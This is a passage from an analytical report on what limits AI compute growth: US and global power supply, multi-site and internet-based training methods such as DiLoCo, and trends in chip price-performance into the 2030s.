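Gas is the usual choice because developers can build gas plants fairly fast and without waiting for a grid connection. Three companies make about 85% of gas turbines. GE Vernova plans to make 24 GW a year by 2028 and Siemens Energy more than 30 GW, while Mitsubishi Heavy plans to double its output. Ho and colleagues calculate that GE Vernova and Siemens Energy will together make over 200 GW by 2030. The makers earn 20–40% of their revenue in the United States, and grid planners count on only about 80% of gas capacity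 at peak demand. If the US share of turbines matches its share of revenue, these turbines would give the country about 30–65 GW of dependable power.

Combined-cycle plants, which use their waste heat to generate more electricity, cost about $1,500 per kilowatt and take three to four years from order to operation. But turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, and buyers can now wait five years or more for delivery. Turbine makers went through a long period of weak demand, so they are mostly adding capacity inside their existing factories. Their caution will probably limit supply in the early 2030s more than the cost of new factories will.

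Data centres can also generate their own power on site, with fuel cells, ship engines or small turbines based on aircraft engines. The turbines take 18–24 months to arrive and start running. Patel counts 16 manufacturers of such gas equipment and thinks buyers can afford up to $3,500 per kilowatt. He expects about half of the capacity added at the end of the decade to bypass the grid, and the various technologies together to supply hundreds of gigawatts.

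The IEA expects only 15–27 GW of on-site gas power worldwide by 2030. A site without grid backup also needs 30–70% more generating capacity than its load, in case some generators fail. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) puts the US pipeline of such projects at 47 GW, but satellite images show land clearing or construction at only about a fifth of the sites the IEA tracks. Patel relies on orders, which companies can cancel or resell. The satellite images are stronger evidence, but mainly for the next two years, because small turbines ordered in 2028 could still be running by 2030.

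Solar power has more room to grow. The US installs about 40 GW a year, which Ho and colleagues divide by five to estimate that each year's installations could support 8 GW of data-centre load. A steady gigawatt would take about 150 square kilometres of panels, but the country has enough sunny land for thousands of gigawatts, and panels aren't scarce. The main limits are permits, installation and grid connections, which can take five to seven years. A site with its own panels, batteries and some backup gas could be ready in about two years. By the end of 2025, though, Ho and colleagues knew of no plans for a gigawatt-scale data centre running mainly on solar power.

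New nuclear plants will open too late to supply much power to data centres before 2030. Technology companies have signed agreements for 45 GW of small reactors, up from 25 GW at the end of 2024, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, but many are conditional. The first small reactors should start operating around 2030. According to NS Energy's summary of the IEA's projections, nuclear plants of all sizes will add about 175 TWh a year for data centres by 2035, equal to 20 GW running constantly.

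The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, claims that better equipment could also free up to 100 GW of capacity on existing US power lines. But the median US power plant's wait for a grid connection has grown from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*.

Data centres may get new power fastest by using less of it when demand peaks. Utilities build enough plants to meet demand on the hottest days, so much of their capacity sits idle for the rest of the year. According to a Duke University study described in CFR's *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out*, the existing system can already power very large additions of data centres. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that data centres could use 76 GW of spare capacity if they cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, with partial cuts spread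 over about 85 hours, or 126 GW if they cut it by 1%. Google has agreed to such cuts in Indiana and Tennessee, but nobody has tried them on nearly this scale.

| Source | Possible supply | Lead time | Main limit in the 2030s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines | Over 50 GW a year worldwide by 2028 | Three to four years, or more with the backlog | How far turbine makers expand |
| On-site gas | 15–27 GW worldwide by 2030 (IEA), or hundreds of gigawatts (Patel) | 18–24 months for small turbines | Spare generators, fuel supply and permits |
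| Solar with batteries | About 8 GW of steady US supply a year at present | Two years off the grid, five to seven with a connection | Permits, installation and land near sites |
| Nuclear | About 20 GW of steady supply worldwide by 2035 | First small reactors around 2030 | Construction and new designs |
| Grid upgrades | Up to 100 GW in the US, once | Varies by line | Regulation |
| Flexible demand | 76–126 GW in the US, once | Short, where utilities agree | No further gain once data centres use the spare capacity |

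Flexible demand and better use of existing lines could be the largest US sources of additional power this decade, but they are one-off gains. Once data centres have used the spare capacity, each further gigawatt needs a new plant, so supply may be harder to increase in the 2030s than it looks now.

### Build rates in the United States, China and the Gulf

China adds far more power capacity than the United States. In 2025 it added 434 GW of wind and solar, while the US added 53 GW of utility-scale generation and storage, according to the Tech Trenches newsletter *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*. These figures aren't directly comparable, and a gigawatt of solar panels averages much less than a gigawatt over a year. Dividing the Chinese figure by five to allow for this still gives about 87 GW of average output from one year's construction, not far below the 100 GW that Ho and colleagues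 assume for all US AI in 2030.

China has more spare power than any other country but is short of chips to use it. After touring China's AI hubs, the technology analyst Rui Ma reported that people there treat energy as a "solved problem", according to Fortune (2025). In her newsletter, Ma writes that China's difficulty is turning electricity into computing, because its own chips are less efficient.

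Developers plan almost 10 GW of data centres in the Middle East, roughly ten times the region's current capacity. That could help individual American companies but would meet only a small part of the demand if chip output grew to 115 GW a year. Data centres there also face a military risk, and the IEA reports that data centres in conflict zones have already been attacked.

### Whether higher prices will bring enough power

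Electricity is cheap compared with the chips it runs. If on-site generating equipment costs $2,000 more per kilowatt than a combined-cycle plant, it adds $2 billion, or 4%, to the roughly $50 billion cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. Patel calculates that doubling the price of power would raise the cost of running an H100 from $1.40 to about $1.50 an hour. Ho and colleagues estimate that chips cost about ten times as much as power in leading data centres. They expect power shortages to add "months — but not years" to construction.

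As with ASML's lithography machines, this shows that AI companies can pay more, not that suppliers can deliver quickly. Patel answers that power can come from many sources. A buyer who can't get a large turbine can use a ship engine, a fuel cell or solar panels, all of which have much simpler supply chains than advanced chips.

Others consider power the tighter limit. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on US computing capacity. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said his company is short of power rather than chips. Epoch AI has itself warned that developers could get enough chips and capital but run short of power by 2030, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Anthropic believes that American AI will need at least 50 GW by 2028 and that the US energy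 system isn't equipped to supply it.

Connection queues are the clearest sign of trouble. Requests to connect large users to the Texas grid, most of them data centres, grew from about 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026. The state's record peak demand is 85 GW. Developers will never build many of these projects, but the grid operator has to study the requests and decide which are serious. Patel thinks developers in Texas can avoid much of the red tape they meet elsewhere.

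Skilled labour is also scarce. About 5,000 people worked on the Abilene site at its peak. At the same number of workers per gigawatt, building 100 GW at once would take more than 400,000 people, about half the 800,000 electricians Patel's interviewer thinks the US has. Patel calls labour a "humongous constraint" and expects electricians' wages to double or triple. He thinks companies will cope by bringing in workers from abroad and having factories in Asia assemble whole rows of servers, including cooling and wiring.

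Local opposition is harder to overcome with money. In the second quarter of 2025, opponents blocked or delayed 20 US data-centre projects worth an estimated $98 billion. Developers could move to less populated areas, but so far they mostly haven't. Kauf finds that 19 of the 21 large AI data centres under construction in the US are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people.

### Data centres in orbit

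Elon Musk wants to avoid these problems by putting AI chips in space. Solar power there is almost free once the equipment is in orbit, and Musk argues that companies won't get permits for hundreds of gigawatts on Earth.

Patel doesn't expect orbital data centres to make sense this decade. They would save on electricity, which is a small part of the cost, but add expense elsewhere. About 15% of newly installed Blackwell chips need attention, which can mean replugging them or returning them to the manufacturer, and this would be very difficult in orbit. Companies could test the chips on Earth first, but taking them apart and launching them might take six months, a tenth of a five-year working life. Large models also run across many chips, so satellites would need laser links far faster than those Starlink uses now. Orbital data centres would also need the same scarce chips as those on the ground.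 Patel thinks they could become useful much later, perhaps after 2035, if chips become plentiful and land and power become the main limits.

### Which limit comes first

The United States probably has enough options to supply the 100 GW that Ho and colleagues consider. They estimate that the two largest turbine makers could provide 30–65 GW by 2030, solar 40 GW and flexible demand 76–126 GW, or roughly 150–230 GW altogether. Other users will take some of this, but the total leaves out Mitsubishi's turbines, most on-site equipment and grid upgrades.

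The moderate path for chip output would need about 300 GW of additional US power by the end of 2030. On that path, demand would outgrow these sources around 2029, about when Patel expects lithography machines to become the main limit on chips. Developers would then need the hundreds of gigawatts of on-site power that Patel predicts, or have to build more data centres abroad. Chips are likely to remain the tighter limit worldwide, but power is already just as tight at individual sites and could become so across the United States by the end of the decade.

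So far, waiting for electrical power seems to have delayed new AI computing capacity by months rather than years. Epoch AI estimates that only 60–80% of the capacity sold by the end of 2025 was running. With the stock tripling every year, that gap equals a lag of about two and a half to five and a half months between sale and use, which includes shipping and installation as well as any wait for power.

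A constant delay postpones growth without slowing it. Growth slows only if waiting times keep lengthening or suppliers can't keep increasing the power they add each year. Suppose that in the 2030s suppliers can add only a fixed number of gigawatts for AI each year, while chips do 30% more computing per watt each year. The total computing power of the chips added each year would then grow about 1.3x annually, instead of the roughly 1.6x that chip factories might allow.

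Even if AI got no additional power, owners could replace old chips with more efficient ones. Compute would grow slowly at first, because most chips would still be fairly new, and eventually by about 30% a year. A power shortage could therefore make the taper steeper and growth lower than the chip limit alone would, but it is unlikely to cause a stall.

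## Experiments in training one model across many sites

A country can have enough power for AI but no single site that could supply a very large training run. PYMNTS reports that if the trend Epoch AI measured in early 2025 continues, the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would need 9 GW, the output of nine nuclear reactors. Developers could instead split the run among smaller sites. In multi-site training, a company connects several data centres with dedicated fast links, while in decentralised training, machines that may have different owners work together over the ordinary internet. The two differ so much in scale that evidence about one is of little use in judging the other.

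### Why training needs constant communication

A language model learns from text in large batches. After each batch, the chips calculate a gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction to adjust each of the model's parameters. In data-parallel training, each group of chips holds its own copy of the model and processes part of the batch. The groups then average their gradients so every copy makes the same adjustment. They do this at every step, and a large run takes hundreds of thousands or millions of steps.

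Links inside a data centre are fast enough to train one model across many servers. *Agora* (2026) gives typical speeds of hundreds of gigabytes a second within a server and tens of gigabytes a second between servers. Such speeds are much harder to get over long distances.

At 16 bits per parameter, a model with one trillion parameters has a gradient of 16 terabits. If the model is trained across two sites, each site sends half of its gradient to the other, adds the half it receives to the matching half of its own, and sends back the result, so it sends 16 terabits at every step. (With more sites, the amount each one sends rises towards twice the size of the gradient.) If a step takes five seconds of computing and the exchange may add no more than 5% to this, as in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, the sites have a quarter of a second for the exchange. They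 therefore need a link of 64 terabits a second in each direction, which is about a third of the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable.

On a business internet connection of 10 gigabits a second, each exchange would take 27 minutes, and a run of a million steps would take about 50 years.

### How DiLoCo reduces communication

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed a method from Google DeepMind that needs far fewer exchanges. The name stands for Distributed Low-Communication, and one round works as follows:

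1. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own share of the data for H steps, without contacting the others. It uses AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models.
3. Site i subtracts its new parameters from the shared starting point. The difference, θ − θᵢ, is its net change over all H steps.
4. The k sites average their net changes: Δ = (1/k) × Σ(θ − θᵢ).
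5. A second, "outer" optimiser treats Δ as if it were a gradient and updates θ. It uses Nesterov momentum, which carries part of the direction of earlier updates into the next one. Every site then receives the new θ.

With H at 500, the sites communicate once every 500 steps. The copies of the model may drift apart between exchanges, and their average may be worse than one model trained together.

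Google's researchers later added two improvements. The sites can send the model one piece at a time while their chips keep computing, and they can send 4 bits per value instead of 16. The table applies these methods to the trillion-parameter example. In every row but the first, the chips keep computing during the exchange.

| Exchange between two sites | Data each site sends | Time available | Link speed needed, gigabits a second |
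|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, while the chips wait | 16 terabits | 0.25 seconds | 64,000 |
| Every step, during computing | 16 terabits | 5 seconds | 3,200 |
| Every 30 steps | 16 terabits | 150 seconds | 107 |
| Every 500 steps | 16 terabits | 2,500 seconds | 6.4 |
| Every 500 steps, at 4 bits per value | 4 terabits | 2,500 seconds | 1.6 |

### Effects on model quality

The first tests used small models, with 60 to 400 million parameters. In the main test, eight workers trained a 150-million-parameter model and communicated every 500 steps. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 of an ordinary run with the same compute and number of steps. An ordinary run that spread the same compute over eight times as many steps reached 14.72, but would have taken eight times as long.

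*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, tested whether this holds as models grow, using models of up to 10 billion parameters with H at 30. The penalty grew with the number of copies but shrank with the size of the model. With eight copies, the loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training at 35 million parameters, but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. At 10 billion parameters, the loss with two copies was slightly lower than in ordinary training, and with four copies it was 0.29% higher.

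Loss falls slowly as compute rises, so these small percentages are more useful when converted into compute. On the study's own scaling curve, offsetting the 1.1% penalty would take about 25% more training compute, and offsetting the 0.29% penalty would take about 6% more. For a company whose training compute quadruples every year, 25% is about two months of growth. Charles and colleagues calculated the communication times for idealised networks instead of measuring them between real sites.

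The newest version from Google also drops the requirement that the sites stay in step. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) divides the chips into "learners" that never wait for each other. Each learner sends pieces of its model to a central synchroniser. Once enough learners have sent theirs, the synchroniser waits briefly for late ones, then updates the shared copy, giving more weight to learners that have processed more data.

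*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes training a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four regions of the United States. The learners used links of 2–5 gigabits a second, which the paper considers fairly achievable with the connections that data centres already have. Training ran about as fast as it did with the same system in one data centre. Ordinary data-parallel training over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower, but the paper calls this second comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth in advance. In separate tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, the method reached an average benchmark accuracy of 64.1%, against 64.4% for ordinary training.

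Acker and colleagues, however, found that their variant of DiLoCo did worse than ordinary training. Compression also has a limit. In Google's tests, sending 4 bits per value raised the loss by only 0.09%, but sending 2 bits raised it by 32%. The models in Google's quality comparisons had at most 10 billion parameters, while frontier models can have trillions. The shrinking penalty in the scaling study is a good reason to expect the method to work at that size, but this is still an extrapolation.

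### Data centres linked by private fibre

Companies that can afford their own fibre may not need DiLoCo. Epoch AI says Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several data-centre buildings using ordinary data parallelism, and suspects there were two to four buildings close together. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft plans to link its Fairwater site in Wisconsin and other large data centres in a network that can train one model across several regions.

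Epoch AI designed a 10 GW training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States to find out how far this approach could go. Each site would be near a gas plant with 300–800 MW of spare capacity, and a 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre would connect them. The cluster would contain about 3.7 million Nvidia GPUs and could carry out 5×10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

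Epoch AI assumed a model of 72 trillion parameters and an exchange of gradients at every step, which makes this a demanding test. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel round the ring. A link of 6 petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of the MAREA cable, would transmit the gradient in about another 190 milliseconds. Each step takes about five seconds of computing, so communication would add at most five days to the 100-day run.

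Even such fast links would be a small part of the total cost. The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, while the data centres would cost $90 billion and their server racks another $150 billion.

The weakest assumption is the batch size. Epoch AI's five-second step assumes batches of 1.1 billion tokens (word fragments), a size extrapolated from research on smaller runs. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used at most 63 million. If batches larger than that didn't help, the run would need over 30 million steps of about 0.27 seconds each. An exchange that takes 5% of such a step would have to finish in 14 milliseconds, less time than light takes to go round the ring, so more bandwidth wouldn't solve the problem. Developers would have to keep computing during the exchange, use fewer and closer sites, or turn to methods like DiLoCo.

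Epoch AI expects companies to keep preferring large single campuses as long as they can get the power for them. A network of sites has more points of failure and needs permits in many states, and a future training method might need more communication than long links can carry. But utilities are often reluctant to build for one very large customer that might go bankrupt, and the long wait for a grid connection is even longer for large sites. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to split clusters of over 10 GW among sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts.

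### Training over the internet

Decentralised projects work with much slower links. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that ordinary data-parallel training of a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take 5,000 years at that speed.

The start-up Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on one trillion tokens. The training used up to 14 groups of machines, with 112 H100 chips in all. The groups synchronised every 100 steps and sent 8 bits per value. They typically computed for 38 minutes and then communicated for seven, so communication took about a sixth of their time. Epoch AI estimated that the model was about as capable as a conventionally trained model that used a similar amount of compute.

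Later projects have trained larger models. The developers of DiLoCoX, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2025), claim to have trained a 107-billion-parameter model over links of only 1 gigabit a second. They report that training was 357 times faster than with plain data parallelism, with negligible loss of quality.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens by participants who could join or leave freely. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which ruled out home computers. Participants exchanged data every 30 steps, sending only the largest 64 of every 4,096 values, at 2 bits each. This compression made each message more than 146 times smaller and, combined with the less frequent exchanges, reduced total communication about 4,400-fold. Participants saved what they hadn't sent and added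 it to later messages, which probably explains why such severe compression didn't ruin the model. Software also checked whether each contribution improved the model, since anyone could have submitted a useless or harmful one.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on the knowledge test MMLU, slightly above the 65.6% of Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as much text. It did worse than Llama 2 on several tests of common sense. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled, because the models' training data and methods differ. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so a model that matches it is still far behind the frontier.

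The table compares these runs with Grok 4 and with three hypothetical runs from Epoch AI's two studies. The figure for Covenant-72B is an estimate based on the standard six operations per parameter per token.

| Training run | Training compute, FLOP | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6×10²² | about 8,000 times less |
| Covenant-72B | 5×10²³ | about 1,000 times less |
| 100 days on a network the size of Folding@home at its peak (hypothetical) | 2×10²⁵ | 25 times less |
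| Grok 4 | 5×10²⁶ | – |
| Network worth as much as Bitcoin's equipment (hypothetical) | 3×10²⁷ | 6 times more |
| 10 GW over 23 linked sites (hypothetical) | 5×10²⁸ | 100 times more |

Folding@home, which simulates proteins, is the largest project so far to run on volunteers' computers. People have contributed about $30 billion worth of equipment to Bitcoin's network, which pays them for it.

Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralised training runs had grown about 20x a year since 2020, while frontier training compute grew 5x a year. If both trends held, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. But fast growth is easier from a small base, and it may already have slowed. Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1 in late 2024, and Covenant-72B, published in March 2026, used eight times as much compute. That is growth of only about 5x a year, roughly the same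 as frontier training, so the gap wouldn't close.

Training across many small participants also reduces model quality more than training across a few large sites. Epoch AI estimates from the scaling study that going from one copy of the model to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. This penalty is larger than the 25% above because the single copy in this comparison also uses DiLoCo's outer optimiser, which does better than ordinary training. If the pattern continued, a run with 10,000 copies would need six times as much compute as a centralised one. Epoch AI thinks frontier-scale training over the internet is probably technically feasible but doesn't expect these projects to gather enough chips this decade. Frontier companies have little reason to try it, since they can build more efficient data centres.

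### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread

This section has so far covered pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of answers that succeeded more likely.

Generating the attempts takes more chip time than learning from them, and the machines that generate them don't need to communicate with each other. Each one receives a copy of the model and sends back text. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is perhaps 40 kilobytes, while the gradient of a 32-billion-parameter model is 64 gigabytes. Every generating site also needs the updated model from time to time. This transfer is large but less urgent than a gradient exchange, because sites can keep working with a version two to five updates old while the new one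 is sent in the background.

Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 groups of machines produced attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model. The machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that trained the model, partly because Prime Intellect discarded sets of attempts that gave the model nothing to learn from. The company trained INTELLECT-3, a larger successor, in a centralised setting, so even a company that specialises in decentralised training doesn't always choose it.

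Reinforcement learning makes multi-site training more practical for frontier companies, because distant sites can generate attempts while one tightly connected cluster updates the model. Epoch AI expects much of the compute in a 10 GW cluster to go to this kind of work, which would need far less bandwidth than its 23-site example.

### The chips and power a spread-out run still needs

Spreading a training run across sites lets a company use more of its chips for one model. At the end of 2025, the largest data centres held about 300,000 H100-equivalents. One of them, Anthropic's New Carlisle site, had a quarter of the company's total. Anthropic could therefore have run a training job at most four times as large by combining all its sites, which would have left no chips for customers or experiments. A company can make this gain only once. A fourfold gain equals about a year of growth in training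 compute at the recent rate, and would equal more than three years if compute grows only 1.5x a year in the 2030s.

Google's asynchronous method can also combine different generations of chips in one run, so older chips remain useful for longer. It also loses less time to chip failures. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, eight learners spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that can continue with fewer chips after a failure. The failure rate was arbitrary and deliberately harsh. A company could use the same method within a single campus.

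Training across many sites does not increase the number of chips that factories produce. The 10 GW cluster that Epoch AI described in 2025 would have needed about as much computing power as all the AI chips then in use. Fibre could have connected its chips for less than 0.2% of the $240 billion that the buildings and racks would cost, but someone would still have had to make and pay for the chips.

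Training across many sites doesn't increase total power either. The 23-site example uses the existing grid's spare capacity. Epoch AI concludes that securing power is "unlikely to significantly slow AI scaling". Its example supports this for a single 10 GW run when no single large site is available, but the moderate path for chip output would require about 30 times as much additional power in the United States by the end of 2030.

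## The record and outlook of computing per dollar

If budgets stop rising, compute will grow only as fast as chip price-performance improves. Most of the calculations so far have assumed an improvement of 1.4x a year, which compounds to 29-fold over ten years. A rate of 1.3x would give only 14-fold growth, and 1.5x would give 58-fold.

### How price-performance is measured

Estimates of price-performance differ because researchers define both speed and price in different ways.

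The price of computing can refer to a chip, a server or a whole data centre. In the comments under *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $22 billion for Nvidia's products, $34 billion for all the computing equipment, and about $50 billion including buildings and infrastructure. A drop in chip prices therefore reduces the total cost by a much smaller percentage.

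Buyers also pay different prices. For the chips Google and Amazon design themselves, Epoch AI counts what the companies pay manufacturers, but its prices for Nvidia's chips include Nvidia's profit. This is one reason Google's TPU v6e appears to deliver 2.5 times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's GB300.

Speed usually means the peak number of operations per second listed on the chip's specification sheet. Halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles this speed. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses speed on 32-bit numbers, although modern AI training mostly uses shorter ones. Epoch AI's newest estimate multiplies operations by bits, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long leaves the result unchanged.

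Peak speed also leaves out memory and the links between chips, which can matter just as much. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year while peak 8-bit computing power grew 2.6x. Each unit of peak computing power therefore provided almost 1.8 times as much capacity to run agents as it had a year earlier.

Inflation makes less difference. Epoch AI's newest growth rate is 49% a year in constant dollars and 45% without the adjustment.

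### The measured trends

| Measure | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar across chip generations | Since the early 2010s | 1.32x | – |
| 16-bit speed per dollar of hardware, leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | about 1.32x | – |
| Computing per dollar of the average AI chip purchase | 2023–2025 | 1.49x | 1.36–1.66x |
| 16-bit speed per watt, leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 1.34x | 1.25–1.43x |

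The first figure comes from Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), which gives a doubling time of 2.5 years. The second follows from growth rates in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, where the speed of leading systems grew 2.5x a year and their hardware cost grew 1.9x a year. That cost includes processors and network switches but not buildings, and individual estimates could be wrong by a factor of three.

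Earlier estimates fall in a similar range. Rahman's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (2024) puts growth at about 1.3x a year. An older study by Epoch AI found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.95 years for the top GPUs (1.26x a year) and every 2.07 years for the GPUs that AI researchers typically used (1.40x a year).

The newest figure, 1.49x a year, is weak evidence of an acceleration because it covers less than three years and only one full change of chip generation. Price-performance improved 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled annually as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI got 1.49x by fitting a trend line through all twelve quarters, while comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 1.40x.

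The 1.49x also covers chips alone. Suppose the $22 billion of Nvidia products in a one-gigawatt data centre becomes 1.49x cheaper per operation each year. The other $28 billion pays for things like cooling, wiring and buildings. Their cost depends largely on how much power the chips draw, so suppose their cost per operation falls only as fast as energy efficiency improves, by 1.34x a year. The whole data centre then delivers 1.40x as much computing per dollar after a year. This brings the newest estimate back to the rate Nesov uses.

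### Where the gains came from

One commenter on Nesov's essay estimates that computing speed per square millimetre of chip has grown about 1.35x a year, with about 1.25x coming from fitting in more transistors and about 1.1x from better chip design.

Price-performance can also jump without smaller transistors, as it did with Blackwell. Nesov puts the full cost of an H100 in a large cluster at about $45,000 and that of a Blackwell chip at about $55,000. The Blackwell chip is 2.5 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic, but it contains two processors, so each is 1.25 times as fast as an H100. The cost per processor fell from $45,000 to $27,500, which contributed more to the gain than the extra speed. Since the H100 and Blackwell belong to the same manufacturing generation, the gain must have come mostly from design, packaging, denser racks or pricing. Nesov's figures are too rough to determine how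 much each contributed.

| Source of gain | Past size | Can it recur in the 2030s? |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | About 1.25x a year | Yes, but probably more slowly |
| Chip design | About 1.1x a year | Yes, though nobody can say how |
| Shorter number formats | About 2x per halving | Hardly, since formats are already down to 8 or 4 bits |
| Packaging and networking | No separate estimate | Partly |
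| Lower profit margins | Little so far at Nvidia | Once |

Developers have already had most of the gain available from shorter number formats. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that the performance of leading company-owned systems grew 2.7x a year when measured at a fixed 16 bits, while that of the largest systems grew about 3.0x when measured at their fastest format. Shorter formats may therefore have added about 11% a year. The growth rates in the earlier table mostly exclude this gain, so they needn't fall when it ends, but developers will have to do without it in the 2030s.

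Modern data centres already waste little electricity on cooling and power conversion, so one source of energy efficiency gains is also nearly exhausted. Improvements there contributed less than 5% a year, and almost all the remaining gains came from better chips.

Nesov warns against sorting gains too neatly into lasting and one-off. Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more transistors per chip, was probably a series of one-off improvements, and people at any given time knew about only some of them, so a list of future sources of improvement will always look less complete than a list of exhausted ones.

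### How much lower margins could save

Lower profits for chip sellers are the most obvious way computing could get cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the components of AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon cost $52 billion in 2025. The quarterly figures in its price-performance data show that buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips that year. The two totals don't cover exactly the same chips, but components seem to make up only about a quarter of the price. The rest pays for research, software and other costs as well as profit.

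If a fraction *m* of a data centre's cost disappears, the same money buys 1/(1 − *m*) times as much computing. At Nesov's upper limit of 60%, it buys 2.5 times as much, a gain that would otherwise take a little under three years with computing per dollar growing 1.4x a year. He therefore takes 2.8 years off his 22-year estimate.

The realistic saving is probably smaller. Nesov later estimated that Nvidia's margin was only about 25% of a data centre's cost. Removing the whole margin would give 1.33 times as much computing per dollar, equivalent to ten months of progress. Nvidia won't give up all of its margin, although Google's chips already compete with it.

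Reusing buildings could save a similar amount. Nesov imagines an AI company that spends $200 billion every two years, $140 billion on computing hardware and $60 billion on the site. Once new chips stop needing more power and cooling than the old ones, the company can keep the site and spend the full $200 billion on hardware, which buys 1.43 times as much. This gain would also happen once, but it would come in the 2030s, when budgets might have stopped growing.

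### Product plans and forecasts for the 2030s

Chipmakers' product plans give little information about the 2030s. Nvidia releases major new hardware about every two years, and its Rubin Ultra is due around 2027. Wing VC's *The Memory Triopoly* calculates that Rubin Ultra will have about 500 times the computing power of Nvidia's P100 from 2016, but only 18 times the memory. Part of the 500-fold gain comes from putting more silicon in each package and using numbers with fewer bits, so the figure overstates the gain in computing per dollar.

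The gap between computing power and memory is a reason to expect slower progress. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, chip designers generally plan to add more stacks of memory and make them taller and faster. Memory is already the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while the processors' share stayed at 13–14%. Even if processors keep getting cheaper, price-performance will improve more slowly unless memory gets cheaper too.

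Google's TPUs are also improving quickly. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and their combined computing power doubled, so the average TPU shipped was about 20% more powerful. A shift from Nvidia's chips to TPUs could raise average price-performance for several years, until most buyers who can switch have done so.

The commenter who estimated the sources of past gains also offers one of the few forecasts that reach well past 2030, which assumes that AGI hasn't arrived by 2045. It expects chipmakers to move to 2-nanometre and 1.4-nanometre processes using ASML's more precise High-NA lithography machines, and later to use a planned generation of machines called Hyper-NA. Transistor density grows 1.1–1.2x a year, and speed per square millimetre about 1.25x. Manufacturing costs fall about 5% a year, and Nvidia's margin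 disappears, which adds a fourfold gain spread over the whole period. Together, these changes increase computing per dollar about 1.4x a year.

The fourfold gain looks much too large for a whole data centre. Nesov's 25% margin would reduce it to 1.33-fold and the forecast to about 1.33x a year. If transistor density and design each improved only 1.1x a year, with the same fall in manufacturing costs, the total would be about 1.27x a year before any change in margins. At that rate, computing per dollar would grow 11-fold in a decade, compared with 29-fold at 1.4x.

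Nesov doubts that anyone can predict the trend this far ahead from particular technologies. He prefers to rely on the long-run trend, which has outlasted many of the methods that sustained it. That seems fair, but the long-run trend is closer to 1.3x than 1.4x in several of the measurements, and it comes from decades in which spending on chip research kept rising.

### Whether cheaper chips depend on rising spending

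The last point is the basis of Todd's objection that hardware gains might stop if chip spending levels off and research budgets level off with it. Todd expects most future growth in those budgets to come from AI chips.

Computing per dollar would probably keep improving even if spending levels off. Research budgets would stop growing but stay at their highest level ever. When each advance is harder than the last, a fixed budget still buys gains, though smaller ones each year. Research from the boom will also keep reaching the market for years.

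Nesov also suggests that chips might follow an experience curve, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time an industry's cumulative output doubles. The large production runs of the 2020s would then make chips cheaper even without more research.

Even if computing per dollar improves with cumulative output, as experience curves assume, the gains shrink when production stops growing quickly, because cumulative output then takes longer to double. Suppose experience explains the whole 1.4x annual gain during a boom in which the total computing power ever produced triples each year. If spending then freezes, price-performance improves 1.40x in the first year, 1.22x in the second, 1.15x in the third, 1.12x in the fourth and 1.09x in the fifth. The slowdown is gradual, but it leaves annual gains far below the long-run trend.

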